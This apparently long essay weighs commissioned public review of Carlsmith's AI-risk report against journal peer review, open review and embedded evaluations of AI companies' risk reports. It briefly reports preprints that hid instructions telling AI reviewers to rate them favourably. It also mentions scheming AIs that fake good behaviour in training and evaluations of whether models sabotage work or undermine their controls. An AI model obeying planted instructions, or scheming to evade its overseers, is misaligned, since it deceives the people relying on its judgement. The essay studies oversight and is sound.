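Review should come before publication, so that critics can keep bad work out and authors can use their comments. Thorstad treated commissioned reviews of foundation reports as a partial exception, because the foundation usually gets them before it publishes. Carlsmith's draft, however, had already been public for more than three months when Aschenbrenner dated his form. Economists and physicists also routinely post papers before submitting them. Carlsmith had plenty of time to make changes, since he posted the arXiv version six months after publishing the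 first reviews.

Referees should be specialists, normally with a doctorate and several publications on the subject. Carlsmith's reviewers met this standard in philosophy but mostly not in machine learning. A journal might also have struggled to find qualified referees, because no journal specialised in AI risk in 2021 (one for alignment research is now planned).

Referees should be able to reject a manuscript or insist on changes. Thorstad thinks reviewers who can do neither are only expressing opinions. This seems to me his best point. A referee could have refused to recommend publication until Carlsmith defined disempowerment more clearly and argued directly that AI systems would seek power. Both gaps remained in 2022.

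The publisher should not decide whether to publish a report before seeing the reviews. Thorstad had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping a report after negative reviews. In this case, many people had already read the report, so Open Philanthropy could only have withdrawn it.

His remaining point is that referees should be anonymous, and it needs a longer answer because researchers have tested it.

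Thorstad also relied on a survey by Mark Ware, in which 93% of researchers rejected the idea that peer review is unnecessary and 89% said it had improved their last published paper. The second figure is more useful because it concerns revision, but it covers only published papers. Researchers whose papers had been rejected might view peer review less favorably.

### Do signed reviews go easier on the author?

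Thorstad worried that reviewers would go easy on a funder that paid them. He thought publication made this worse, because reviewers would expect most of their readers to be committed effective altruists.

His own review is an awkward example for him. He signed it, and he gave the lowest probability of the twelve reviewers. Soares also signed his and gave the highest, although his institute had received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

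We can't tell from the published reviews what the reviewers held back. The economist who kept a review private may have written more bluntly than the others, or may just have been shyer about publishing. We also don't know what reviewers wrote in any private comments to Open Philanthropy. The two anonymous reviewers gave estimates of 2% and less than 0.001%, while the median among the ten who signed was about 6%. We would expect lower estimates from anonymous reviewers if anonymity made people more willing to dismiss the argument, but two people are far too few to show that it did.

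Medical journals have run randomized experiments on peer review. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) sent each of 125 papers submitted to the BMJ to two reviewers and asked one, chosen at random, to be named to the authors. Editors who didn't know which reviewers had been named rated the quality of their reviews at 3.09 out of 5 on average, and that of the anonymous reviews at 3.06. The clearest drawback was that 35% of reviewers declined when asked to be named, compared with 23% of the others.

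The BMJ then adopted signed reviews and tested the effect of telling reviewers that their reports might be published. In a trial of 471 papers, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers...*) told about half of the reviewers, chosen at random, that their reports might appear online beside the article. The two groups' quality scores differed by only 0.04 points, but those told about possible publication spent 25 minutes longer on their reviews.

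The trial's design leaves much of Thorstad's worry unaddressed, although the result looks like good news for Open Philanthropy's method. Of the people the BMJ approached, 55% declined, all before learning which group they would be in. Many of those whom publicity would have made timid may therefore have left before the comparison began. The other group also signed its reviews, though only for authors and editors to see, so the trial did not compare published reviews with anonymous ones. The BMJ also posted reports only for papers it accepted, so a reviewer who recommended rejection had little reason to expect the report to be published. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, published harsh reviews along with kind ones.

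A quality score may also miss the problem, because a review can be thorough and still too generous. The reviewers' recommendations are a better test:

- In the 1999 trial, named reviewers recommended publishing 56% of papers and anonymous reviewers 51%.
- In the 2010 trial, reviewers who expected publication recommended accepting 62% of papers and the others 57%.
- In a trial at a psychiatry journal, reviewers who signed recommended rejection 18% of the time, and those who did not sign 33%.

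Chance could easily explain the first two gaps, but probably not the third. All three are in the direction Thorstad would predict. The psychiatry reviewers who signed also wrote slightly better and more courteous reports, so signing may make reviewers' verdicts slightly more lenient without making their reasons weaker.

None of these reviewers was judging a report by an organisation that funded their own institute. The BMJ invited confidential complaints about its open review system for nearly five years and received only one. But medicine is a large field, and van Rooyen and colleagues point out that feuds are less likely when reviewers come from a wide pool. In 2021, AI risk had a small pool of reviewers, and Open Philanthropy was the field's largest funder.

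Anonymity can also hide conflicts of interest. Godlee (2002), in *Making Reviewers Visible*, argued for signed reviews while working at BioMed Central, a publisher that already posted them online. She noted that authors who know a reviewer's name can spot conflicts that the editor missed. Readers can do the same. They can criticize Garfinkel's help with Carlsmith's earlier drafts, and the grants to several reviewers' institutes, only because those reviewers signed their reviews.

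### How many mistakes do referees catch?

Researchers have tested peer review by planting mistakes in papers and counting how many the referees found. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect...?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three such papers to 607 BMJ reviewers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

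Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Training made little difference. In an earlier experiment by Godlee and two colleagues, 221 reviewers received the same paper with eight planted errors and commented on an average of two. Asking them to sign their reviews did not change that average.

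Having more reviewers should help. If each has a chance *p* of finding a particular error, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 29%, the rate for the first of the three papers, two referees would find a given error 49% of the time, three would find it 64% of the time, and twelve about 98%. The last figure is much too optimistic, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to find tend to be hard for the others too. Even so, Open Philanthropy's method has a real advantage over a journal that asks two or three people.

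We don't know how many mistakes Carlsmith made, so we can't say what share his reviewers caught. Schroter and colleagues found that referees were particularly likely to miss errors in the context of a study. Carlsmith's reviewers may have had a similar weakness, since unpaid commenters, rather than the reviewers, pointed to Jones's experiments and to the neglected work on systems with little incentive to seek power. In future, Open Philanthropy could measure the share of errors reviewers catch by planting a few in the copies it sends out, provided it corrects them before anyone publishes a review.

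Referees are even worse at detecting fraud. *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (Heesen and Bright, 2021) quotes a criminologist: "reading a paper is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device". Carlsmith's report has no data to fake, but the same limit applies to its forecasts. A referee can check whether an estimate of 65% follows from the reasons given, but not whether it is right.

### Two committees, two verdicts

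If Carlsmith had submitted his report to a journal, the result would have depended heavily on who refereed it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much the choice of reviewers matters. In 2014 its organisers had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43, or 26%. One committee accepted 44 papers and the other 43, but only 22 were on both lists, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

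If the two committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rates, they would have disagreed on about 39% of them. The actual committees did better than chance, mostly because they agreed on which papers to reject. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

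We can run a similar exercise on Carlsmith's twelve reviewers. Seven put the overall probability below his 5% and five put it above. There are 66 ways to choose two of them as referees:

| The two referees' view of Carlsmith's 5% | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both think it too high | 21 | 32% |
| Both think it too low | 10 | 15% |
| They disagree | 35 | 53% |

A fair referee wouldn't reject a paper just because she disagreed with a number in it. But in nearly half of these draws, an editor would have heard from only one side and might have thought that informed opinion was fairly settled.

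Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat...?*, argues that such disagreement is not grounds for condemning peer review. One reason to agree is that editors often choose referees with different skills. If Wallace had checked the logic of Carlsmith's report and an economist had checked the incentives, they might have reached different verdicts even though both did their jobs. Heesen and Bright accept that referees may reasonably weigh scientific virtues differently, but argue that approval by two or three people is then weak evidence that anyone else will find the paper worth reading.

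### What citations can show

Thorstad's evidence that peer review works comes mainly from two studies of citations. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna examined submissions to four leading economics journals and found that papers that referees recommended more strongly later received more citations. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied US National Institutes of Health grants going back to 1980 and found that funded projects with better review scores led to more publications and citations.

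These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that referees' judgements are mostly noise, but they don't show that referees can tell whether a paper is correct. Researchers cite papers because they are useful, fashionable or famous, and sometimes to attack them. Thorstad's papers, for example, add to Carlsmith's citation count. A good recommendation can also help a paper into a prestigious journal, where more people will see it and cite it, whatever its merits. And Li and Agha's reviewers were judging proposals, before the research had produced any results.

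The two measures are sometimes even negatively correlated. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported in 2021 that papers whose findings later failed to replicate had been cited more than papers whose findings held up. Heesen and Bright cite evidence that high-ranking journals retract more papers than others and publish more exaggerated effects. When the 2014 NeurIPS organisers followed up their own experiment seven years later, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers, but some among rejected papers.

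Carlsmith's report would probably do well on a citation count. That tells us that people found his six premises worth discussing, which nobody doubted.

### The case for publishing first

Heesen and Bright want to abolish peer review before publication. Authors would post papers online when they thought them ready, then update them in response to other researchers' comments. Journals would still exist, but they would choose from papers that were already public.

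They judge this plan only by how efficiently it would produce knowledge, and they sort its likely effects into three groups. Some effects look good:

- Results would reach other scientists without months of delay.
- Researchers would decide for themselves what was worth reviewing.
- Libraries would save on subscriptions, which cost individual UK research libraries between £208,000 and £1,386,000 a year in a 2008 survey. Running arXiv cost about $10 per article.
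- Careers would depend less on the opinions of an editor and two or three referees, and more on how the whole field eventually received a paper.

Other effects look neutral. Science would lose a filter for quality and a check against fraud, but they think referees do both jobs too badly for the loss to matter.

Nobody has measured the last group of effects well enough. Journalists and officials would lose the assurance that at least one fairly disinterested expert had approved a paper. The Matthew effect, in which famous researchers get more credit than others for similar work, might also get worse. In a shorter essay, Bright and Heesen compare this advantage to social media, where people who start with many followers find it easiest to gain more.

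Heesen and Bright find some clear benefits and no clear harms, so they conclude that their plan is at least as good as the present system on every measure that can be judged. But this leaves out the effects that can't be judged. If losing the assurance that peer review gives outsiders turned out to be very harmful, that harm could outweigh all the other effects. Heesen and Bright admit this and ask for more research. The risk is probably small for most physics papers, since their main readers are physicists. It is greater for Carlsmith's report, because funders and governments might act on it without being able to check the argument themselves.

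Carlsmith's report went through something close to Heesen and Bright's plan between public draft and published chapter. The big difference is that Heesen and Bright expect critics to come forward because a paper interests them, whereas Open Philanthropy recruited most of Carlsmith's. Recruiting them solved one problem with the plan, the risk that some papers would attract no careful readers. But most authors don't have a funder that will commission a dozen reviews, so this solution could make the Matthew effect worse.

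### Replies to the abolitionists

The philosopher Habgood-Coote calls people like Heesen and Bright "revolutionaries" and distinguishes them from reformers, who would rather fix the journals. The most direct reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), argues that Heesen and Bright ignore the burden of switching systems, overlook ways in which review before publication may help to avoid bias, and neglect the drawbacks of having many more published papers.

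The first objection has no force for a single report. The second has some, because everyone who reviewed Carlsmith's draft knew who had written it and where he worked. A journal can try to hide the author's name, although Godlee notes that in four trials, referees who had not been told the authors' names guessed them correctly in 23% to 42% of cases. Hiding Carlsmith's name would have been hopeless because his draft was already online. The third objection fits AI risk well, because forums publish far more on the subject than anyone can read, and a busy official needs some way to choose what to read.

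Heesen and Bright have since made a more positive argument with Marcus Arvan. Arvan, Bright and Heesen, in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, claim that open review by a crowd should sort papers better than review by a journal's few referees, because more people will judge each paper. The mathematics comes from the theory of juries. If three reviewers each have a chance *p* of judging a paper correctly, and they judge independently, the chance that the majority is right is:

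p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With *p* at 60%, this comes to 65%. With eleven reviewers it rises to 75%, and it keeps rising as the group grows.

By the same calculation, adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate when each reviewer is wrong more often than right. If *p* is 40%, a majority of three is correct only 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 25%. Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, builds a counterexample in which established researchers favour work that agrees with their own. In it, the chance that the crowd lets a truly revolutionary idea through falls towards zero as the crowd grows.

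Both sides of this argument help explain what happened to Carlsmith's draft. The most persistent critics in the open threads thought his estimate was too low, and a thousand more readers from the same forums would probably have made the same criticism. Open Philanthropy did better by inviting people who would never have joined those threads. But neither result strictly applies to his reviewers, since they weren't voting on whether to accept the report and several knew one another's views.

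### When referees did see the argument

Carlsmith's argument eventually went through academic peer review, which allows a direct but rough comparison. His chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* appeared in 2025, more than four years after the draft, with the six premises intact.

This counts against Thorstad's best point. Refereeing gave someone the power to insist on changes, but the disputed structure remained. Perhaps the referees for an edited volume were gentler than a leading journal's would have been, or they asked for changes that readers can't see, or they thought the premises were fine. The press has not published their reports, so outsiders can't tell.

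Journals have also published other people's work on the same argument. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini surveyed it in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (*Philosophy Compass*, 2024). They ask why AI systems might seek power, why they might succeed, why this could be catastrophic and why anyone would deploy such systems. The article covers these questions and a second argument, about runaway growth in AI abilities, in about 8,000 words. The authors give no probabilities for the separate steps, and they advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof.

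The article connects the argument to other scholarship better than the commissioned reviews do. For example, it reports an objection by Müller and Cannon, who think that a system intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also reflect on its goals and change them. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. They also discuss an analysis by Gallow, who found that some supposedly universal subgoals plausibly help most agents and others don't. Carlsmith's reviewers were filling in a questionnaire and had less reason to survey the literature.

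On the central weakness, however, the article makes the same point Garfinkel had made three years earlier. It says that what matters is whether power would help with the goals future systems will actually have, not with most possible goals. The article credits this point to a 2015 paper by Goertzel, so Garfinkel wasn't the first to make it either.

Turner and his co-authors first posted their theorems on power-seeking in 2019, and NeurIPS published them after peer review in 2021. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it predicts how trained systems will behave. The referees evidently accepted the paper without resolving that question, much as Carlsmith's critics didn't persuade him to give up his premises.

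These dates don't measure how long refereeing took, because some authors started later than Carlsmith. Even so, a reader who wanted careful criticism of his report could find ten reviews, some of them anonymous, by the end of 2021. Most of the responses in journals didn't appear until 2024 or later.

Thorstad predicted that scholars would ignore work that had skipped peer review, but some paid attention to this report. Bales and colleagues cite the arXiv version several times, and Thorstad has written journal papers about the argument. But Bales worked at the Global Priorities Institute, as Thorstad had, so their attention doesn't show that a sceptical computer science professor with no links to effective altruism would have read the report.

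### Feature by feature

| | Journal peer review | Commissioned review of Carlsmith's report |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often a year or more | Under eight months from draft to first ten reviews |
| Length of text | Usually one article | The whole report |
| Expertise | Two or three specialists, chosen by an editor | Twelve people, strong in philosophy and weak in machine learning |
| Error-catching | About three in nine planted errors per referee, in medicine | Never measured, but more readers |
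| Enforceable revision | Yes | No |
| Visible disagreement | Usually none | Nearly all of it, with the author's replies |
| Standing with outsiders | Widely recognised | Little beyond people who know the field |

The value of each row depends on the reader. Someone deciding how to spend money on AI safety gains most from seeing where reviewers disagree, which a journal would have kept in an editor's files. With public reviews, she can see that Garfinkel doubted Alignment Difficulty and that Wallace doubted the timelines, and she can watch for evidence on whichever seems more important.

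A journalist with an afternoon to decide whether the report is respectable would get a clearer answer from "it passed peer review" than from twelve reviews with probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to 77%. But that answer may be less reliable than she thinks. Heesen and Bright warn that almost anything can pass peer review eventually, because an author can keep trying other journals.

A demanding editor might have got a clearer text out of Carlsmith. Judging by the chapter, though, the loss may be smaller than Thorstad would expect. Open Philanthropy could have had much of the benefit of a journal by asking someone independent to choose the reviewers and then publish a short statement on which objections the revised report had answered. This would have cost little compared with twelve reviews.

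### Published reports and AI reviewers

Journals have since moved closer to what Open Philanthropy did. In June 2025, *Nature* began publishing the referees' reports and the authors' replies with every newly submitted research paper it accepts. Before then, authors could choose whether to publish them. Readers can now see the objections, and editors can still demand changes. Referees can still remain anonymous. *Nature* doesn't publish the reports on rejected papers, which would contain the harshest verdicts.

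Referees have also begun to use language models, with or without permission. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that language models had written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers of another conference, AAAI-26, openly added an AI-written review, without a score, to the human ones. Some authors have tried to exploit AI reviewing. In July 2025, the news organisation Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI systems to review them favourably.

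An AI reviewer would remove one of the main obstacles Carlsmith's report faced, since it can read a very long document and much of the related literature in minutes. It might well have found Jones's experiments before Garfinkel and Carlsmith spent pages debating how much a network can plan. I would give its credences much less weight. Its developer would also have a commercial interest in the answer, because the question is whether products like the reviewer are dangerous.

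## What other arrangements for public review have been tried?

For Carlsmith's report, Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, published nearly everything they wrote, and let none of them block the report or require changes. Other organisations' public reviews differ in who picks the reviewers, who pays them, what readers get to see, and who can block a report or require changes.

### Economists on an economics report

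Two months after Carlsmith's draft went online, Open Philanthropy published another long report with outside reviews. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times its present rate, at some point before 2100. Near the start of the report, he directed readers to the published reviews. In an accompanying blog post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing such growth this century.

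Davidson's reviewers suited their subject better than Carlsmith's did. He thanked ten people for commenting on the report or reviewing drafts in depth, most of them economists whom a journal might well have chosen as referees. Some were closer to Davidson professionally. Garfinkel reviewed a draft, and so did David Roodman, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, whose model of long-run growth was the starting point for the report.

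One of the economists, Ben Jones, thought 30% growth very unlikely but declined to give a probability. Davidson had noted that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, and so might do it again. Jones replied that the ratio depends on an arbitrary starting point. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth seem possible. He thought history showed only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

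He also argued that the economy is held back by whatever it remains bad at. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but the effect on national income was small because corn had become cheap. AI that automated most jobs might likewise leave growth limited by the jobs that remained.

Davidson conceded that the first objection made him less inclined to rely on the ratio. But he said an economist in 1600 could have used it to dismiss 3% growth and been wrong. On bottlenecks, he pointed out that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average income worldwide is about $10,000. If advanced AI brought everyone up to the $1 million level, average income would rise a hundredfold, and he thought this wouldn't take much new physical infrastructure.

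Readers can follow this exchange, as they can Carlsmith's with Garfinkel, and it had a similar result. Davidson's report thanks Jones for his comments but still contains the extrapolation from 3% to 30%, though Davidson calls it naive. Jones gave no number, so nobody can tabulate his view, but his reasons are clear enough that this hardly matters.

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published similar reviews of Carlsmith's 2023 report on "scheming" AIs, meaning systems that fake good behaviour during training to gain power later.

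John Halstead used a more private version of the method for his long report on climate change. He said that the experts from outside the effective altruism movement were paid to review it in depth, and that all of them did. Some reviewers from inside the movement were less thorough because they had less time. This is mild evidence that payment works, although the outsiders may also have been more careful because climate was their subject. Halstead decided for himself whether to publish. A reader later asked whether the reviewers would let Halstead share their comments, so readers had to rely on his account of the experts' views, at least for a time.

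### Ratings without a verdict

The Unjournal, a nonprofit led by the economist David Reinstein, chooses reviewers itself rather than leaving the choice to the author or the author's employer. Its team selects papers that are already online, mostly in economics and other quantitative social science, and pays experts to evaluate them. It then publishes the evaluations with numerical ratings, a manager's summary and any reply from the authors. Evaluators can sign or stay anonymous. The Unjournal doesn't accept or reject papers, and authors can still submit them to a journal.

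Under rates updated in August 2024, the Unjournal pays at least $200 for an evaluation, or $400 for experienced evaluators, and promises an average of at least $450. According to its guide, it has commissioned about 50 evaluations. Two charitable funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, provide the money, and authors pay nothing. Both funders also support work on existential risk, so the Unjournal would not be entirely disinterested if it evaluated a report like Carlsmith's, but the report's publisher would not choose the evaluators.

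Its evaluators rate qualities such as the credibility of a paper's methods, the openness of its reasoning and its usefulness to decision-makers. These ratings differ from the credences that Carlsmith collected, because someone could rate a paper highly and still think its conclusion false. Soares might have done so with Carlsmith's report, which he praised for its clarity while putting the risk about fifteen times higher than the report did.

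The Unjournal's ratings can also be tested sooner than the answers Carlsmith's reviewers gave on Disempowerment, which nobody can score yet. Authors can still publish elsewhere, so the Unjournal can compare its ratings with the standing of the journals that eventually accept the papers. That would show whether evaluators can predict journals' decisions, not whether the papers are right.

The Unjournal has a separate stream for work from think tanks and similar organisations, but it looks for formal quantitative methods, so Carlsmith's report would probably have been a poor fit. Davidson's report, which uses growth models, is closer to what its evaluators are used to.

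### A journal with a reviewer's abstract

The founders of *Alignment*, a journal for AI alignment research announced in 2026, want to keep a journal's power to reject papers while telling readers more about what the referees thought. When they set out their plans, they were still looking for founding editors and called the details tentative.

Reviewers would be anonymous while they discussed a paper with its authors, and the discussion would stay confidential. If the editors accepted the paper, they would publish the reviewers' names by default. One reviewer would also write a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs explaining the paper's strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it. This would appear beside the authors' abstract. The founders argue that an ordinary journal wastes most of a referee's work by reducing it to a yes or no, while a fully public exchange makes people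 defensive and is tedious to read.

An author who can't persuade the reviewer or editor to soften a harsh abstract may withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing. Authors facing the harshest abstracts have the strongest reason to withdraw, so the published abstracts will tend to be the milder ones. The journal also wouldn't publish an abstract for a rejected paper, though reviewers might be free to post their comments elsewhere.

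The journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 for each paper. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week a reviewer beats a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn:

$100 + (20 × $20) + $100 = $600

An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. A 70-page report, about the length of Carlsmith's, would cost $1,500 per reviewer before any bonus. Three reviewers would cost $4,500, while the founders think about $3,000 is reasonable for an average paper. They accept that paying by the page may lead editors to favour short papers.

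The founders tried a cheaper version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, offering $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent and $100 for an abstract. The total was about $850 a paper. They had expected reviewers and authors to quarrel over the abstracts, but very few did. First reports arrived promptly, while replies after the conference were slow, perhaps because the payments didn't depend on them. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet sent out the money or asked reviewers what they thought of the scheme. The trial therefore shows that reviewers will write such abstracts, but gives little evidence about whether pay improves them.

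Reviewers who are paid for quality may suspect that editors rate favourable reviews more highly. Some reviewers, including many government employees, can't accept a fee, so the founders would let them direct the money to charity.

### Reviewing a company's own risk report

AI companies have begun to publish reports on whether their own models could cause a catastrophe. Much of the evidence for these reports is confidential, a problem Carlsmith did not have. In 2025, Anthropic had METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, review its pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work.

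METR (2025) received drafts of Anthropic's report with and without redactions, and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. METR also checked the redactions and found them justified on balance and accurately marked, which readers of the public version could not have verified.

METR takes no payment for this work, which removes the fee that worried Thorstad. But it still depends on companies for access. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

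Revising both documents before publication may hide the reviewer's first objections from readers. METR (2026) dealt with this by publishing separate reviews of the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered the danger of AI automating research and development. It judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and promised another if the final changes affected its opinion. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the private material METR used, including five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

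METR had no veto, but its criticism seems to have led to more revision than that of Carlsmith's reviewers. This is probably because a company that invites a review wants a favourable verdict and can improve its chances by fixing the report first. Carlsmith wanted disagreement and could publish a hostile review without having to act on it.

METR has also reviewed several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company received a private report and approved which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

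METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but it found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

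Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outside readers would have been most useful here, because a dozen more people might have noticed something that the specialists who had seen everything missed. Little is lost by keeping a measurement secret if it has only one reasonable interpretation and a trustworthy reviewer can report it.

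### Evaluators in the office

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR's six evaluators received company equipment and office space. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

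Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. A Ukrainian news report on the agreement (Dmytro Syzov, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms limit Anthropic more than those for the assessment METR published three weeks later, which let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. That assessment had probably begun under an earlier agreement.

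OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They will work with a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee but covers the computing costs.

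Transluce controls its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. The second restriction seems more serious, because companies often use their newest models internally before anyone outside can test them, and an embedded evaluator has the most to add by studying those models. Transluce can at least tell readers which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

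Apollo Research has more time. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but thought the company was backing away from Altman's promise. The pilots may still develop into something closer to employee-level access. Transluce and OpenAI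 plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after their pilot.

The table compares the arrangements with the one for Carlsmith's report.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewers | Who pays them | What readers see | Who can stop or change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | Open Philanthropy | Probably Open Philanthropy | Most reviews, credences and replies | Reviewers can't |
| Davidson's report | Open Philanthropy | Not stated | Reviews, with at least one long reply | Reviewers can't |
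| Halstead's report | Apparently Halstead | Not stated, but outside experts received a fee | The report, at first without the reviews | Halstead |
| The Unjournal | Its own team | The Unjournal, from charitable grants | Evaluations, ratings and replies | Nobody |
| *Alignment* (planned) | Editors | The journal | Accepted papers, each with a reviewer abstract | Editors can reject; authors can withdraw |
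| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | No fee | METR's findings, with redactions | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | No fee | Findings on released models, with redactions | OpenAI can redact or ask for a delay |

### Taking the reviewer's word

Readers don't have to trust Garfinkel to learn from his review. His counterexample of a robot that uses fire exits is good regardless of his personal ties, because anyone can compare it with Carlsmith's claim. Nobody outside Anthropic can check a redacted passage this way, or question the 16 employees whose survey answers supported part of its February report. Readers of METR's reviews therefore have to consider how likely METR is to approve a bad report.

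That question can be put as a formula, in which "sound" means that the company's conclusion is justified:

odds that it is sound after approval = odds before × P(approval | sound) / P(approval | unsound)

In an invented example, a reader thinks a report is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the reviewer approves 90% of sound reports. If the reviewer also approves 20% of unsound reports, approval should raise the reader's confidence that the report is sound from 50% to 82%. If a friendlier reviewer approves 60% of unsound reports, approval should raise it only to 60%. The two reviewers might write identical reviews, so readers need to know how independent the reviewer is as well as the reasons the review gives.

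Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but the criteria don't cover friendships. The same objection applies to Carlsmith's reviewers from Oxford, but it matters less there because anyone can read their arguments.

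Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR's record is some reassurance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer anxious to please would probably have left that out. Still, disagreeing about a warning is easier than telling a company that its most valuable product is too dangerous to use, and these reviews have not yet shown what would happen if a reviewer did that.

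Delay matters more for a company's models than it did for Carlsmith's forecast. The reviews of his draft appeared about eight months after it, which did readers little harm because the question was about 2070. METR's review covered models as they stood on 15 July and came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If METR had found a serious danger, the public would have learned of it after the models had been in use for months, although METR could have warned Anthropic privately much sooner.

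Transluce's agreement partly remedies the problem of redaction. The complete findings, including those on unreleased models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This will let someone besides OpenAI's managers compare the public version with the full one. The public will have to trust the committee to object if the two versions support different conclusions.
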